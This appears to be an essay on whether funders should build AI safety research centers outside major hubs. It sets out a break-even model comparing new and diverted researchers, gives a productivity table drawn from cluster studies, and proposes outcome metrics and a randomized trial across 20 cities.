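If very powerful AI is only two or three years away, a new center may also produce its first good work too late. A commenter under *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of* advises people to move to the "boomtown" for their field, which means Berkeley or London for safety and Washington for governance. This is sensible advice for young people who can legally live and work there.

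### The case for dispersal

Many capable people can't move to London or San Francisco, especially experienced ones with families. One reply to *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* questioned how anyone could pass up a larger part in such consequential events just to avoid moving. That might persuade a single graduate, but it doesn't help someone who can't get a visa or has to care for a sick parent.

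Short timelines can also favor dispersal, because someone waiting for the H-1B lottery could start work at home next month if there were a job there. Having several centers also makes it less likely that a single political change or bankruptcy stops most of the field's work, as long as the centers don't share a main donor.

There are four common objections to opening more centers:

- Starting one is difficult, and the people who could do it well have other valuable work.
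- A community is hard to build without a workspace, but a workspace is hard to justify without a community.
- Centers are expensive.
- They may draw people away from places where they would achieve more.

A group can largely solve the workspace problem by renting a few desks first. Money is an obstacle for individual groups, but a small center costs very little compared with the field's total funding. The demands on founders' time and the loss from drawing people away are more serious problems.

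### When does a new center break even?

Suppose that a new center has 12 people doing safety research. Some are new to the field and wouldn't have joined it otherwise. The rest would have worked in a hub. If a person's output in a hub is 1 and output at the center is *L*, the center increases total output when

new people × *L* > diverted people × (1 − *L*)

Adding "new people × (1 − *L*)" to both sides gives

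new people > all 12 people × (1 − *L*)

So the share of people who are new to the field has to be larger than the share of output each person loses by working outside a hub. If working locally makes people 30% less productive, more than 30% of them have to be new.

The cluster studies give some possible values for *L*. If the hub has 500 people (an illustrative figure) and output per person rises with cluster size at an elasticity *e*, then *L* = (12/500)^*e*. The table uses the estimates from Moretti, from Abou El-Komboz and Fackler, and from Wiebe's correction, which is treated here as zero effect. It extrapolates all three well beyond what the studies tested.

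| Estimate used | Output per person at the center | Share who must be new | Net gain, 10 new and 2 diverted | Net gain, 6 new and 6 diverted | Net gain, 2 new and 10 diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cluster effect (Wiebe) | 100% | Any | +10.0 | +6.0 | +2.0 |
| *e* = 0.068 (Moretti) | 78% | 22% | +7.4 | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| *e* = 0.24 (GitHub) | 41% | 59% | +2.9 | −1.1 | −5.1 |

Gains are measured in units of one hub researcher's yearly output. The result depends most on how many people the center diverts from hubs. The center produces a gain under every productivity estimate if it diverts only two people, but if it diverts ten, it produces a gain only if clusters have no effect. When about half the people would otherwise have been in a hub, the productivity estimate determines whether there is a gain.

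When people leave a hub, their former colleagues may also become a little less productive. If only a small share of the hub leaves, this loss, measured in researchers, is about *e* times the number who leave. If six people left, the hub would lose the equivalent of another 0.4 of a researcher on Moretti's estimate, or 1.4 on the GitHub estimate.

The organizers' time can matter more than this. Suppose two organizers run the center full time, in addition to the 12 researchers, and each would otherwise have achieved as much as two average researchers in a hub. The field then loses 4 units, enough to turn the middle result on Moretti's estimate from +3.4 to −0.6. A center looks much better if its organizers are local people who wouldn't have moved to a hub.

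This trade-off differs between rich and poor countries. A researcher in Munich probably loses little by staying, but could often have moved to London. A researcher in Lagos may lose much more but is less likely to get a visa, so a center there can be worthwhile despite a larger loss per person. For policy work, *L* can be above 1, since a Polish lawyer may achieve more in Warsaw than in London. A center made up of such people produces a net gain even if all of them turned down jobs in a hub.

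The calculation also assumes that new people don't just take jobs that equally good applicants would have filled. The case for a center is therefore weaker if it offers only desks and events than if it creates new paid positions.

### What a funder could track

Attendance and membership are easy to count but say little about whether a center is worth its cost. Better indicators would be:

- how many people moved into full-time safety work, and how many of those jobs didn't exist before
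- how many turned down or left a job in a hub to join the center
- how many people in the city can supervise others, and how many are still there after two years
- how often companies, regulators or researchers elsewhere use the center's work, with the document or test that shows it
- what share of the center's income comes from its largest ultimate donor

The center should ask people when they arrive what other plans they had, because they may remember those plans differently after two successful years. The funder can check a sample of the answers against real job offers, since someone who only hoped to work in Berkeley doesn't count as a diverted researcher.

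Growth alone wouldn't show that a center worked, because funders tend to choose cities where interest is already rising. Studies of professors who change universities face the same problem. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) found that professors published more after moving, but their output had already been rising. When they were compared with similar professors who stayed, the effect of moving was close to zero.

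A large funder could avoid this mistake by listing 20 suitable cities and drawing lots to decide which ten get a center first. It would register the people interested in AI safety in all 20 at the start. After two years, it would count how many of them worked full time in the field, grouping them by the city where they registered. If it grouped them by where they lived now, a center could look successful just by attracting people from the cities still without one.

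If the cities with centers had each produced six new safety workers and the other cities five, a typical center would have added one person, though it could truthfully report six. If both groups had produced six per city, and outsiders used their work equally often, the centers would have made no visible difference. A comparison of only 20 cities could miss a small effect, but a funder would probably want to see a large effect before paying for ten more centers.
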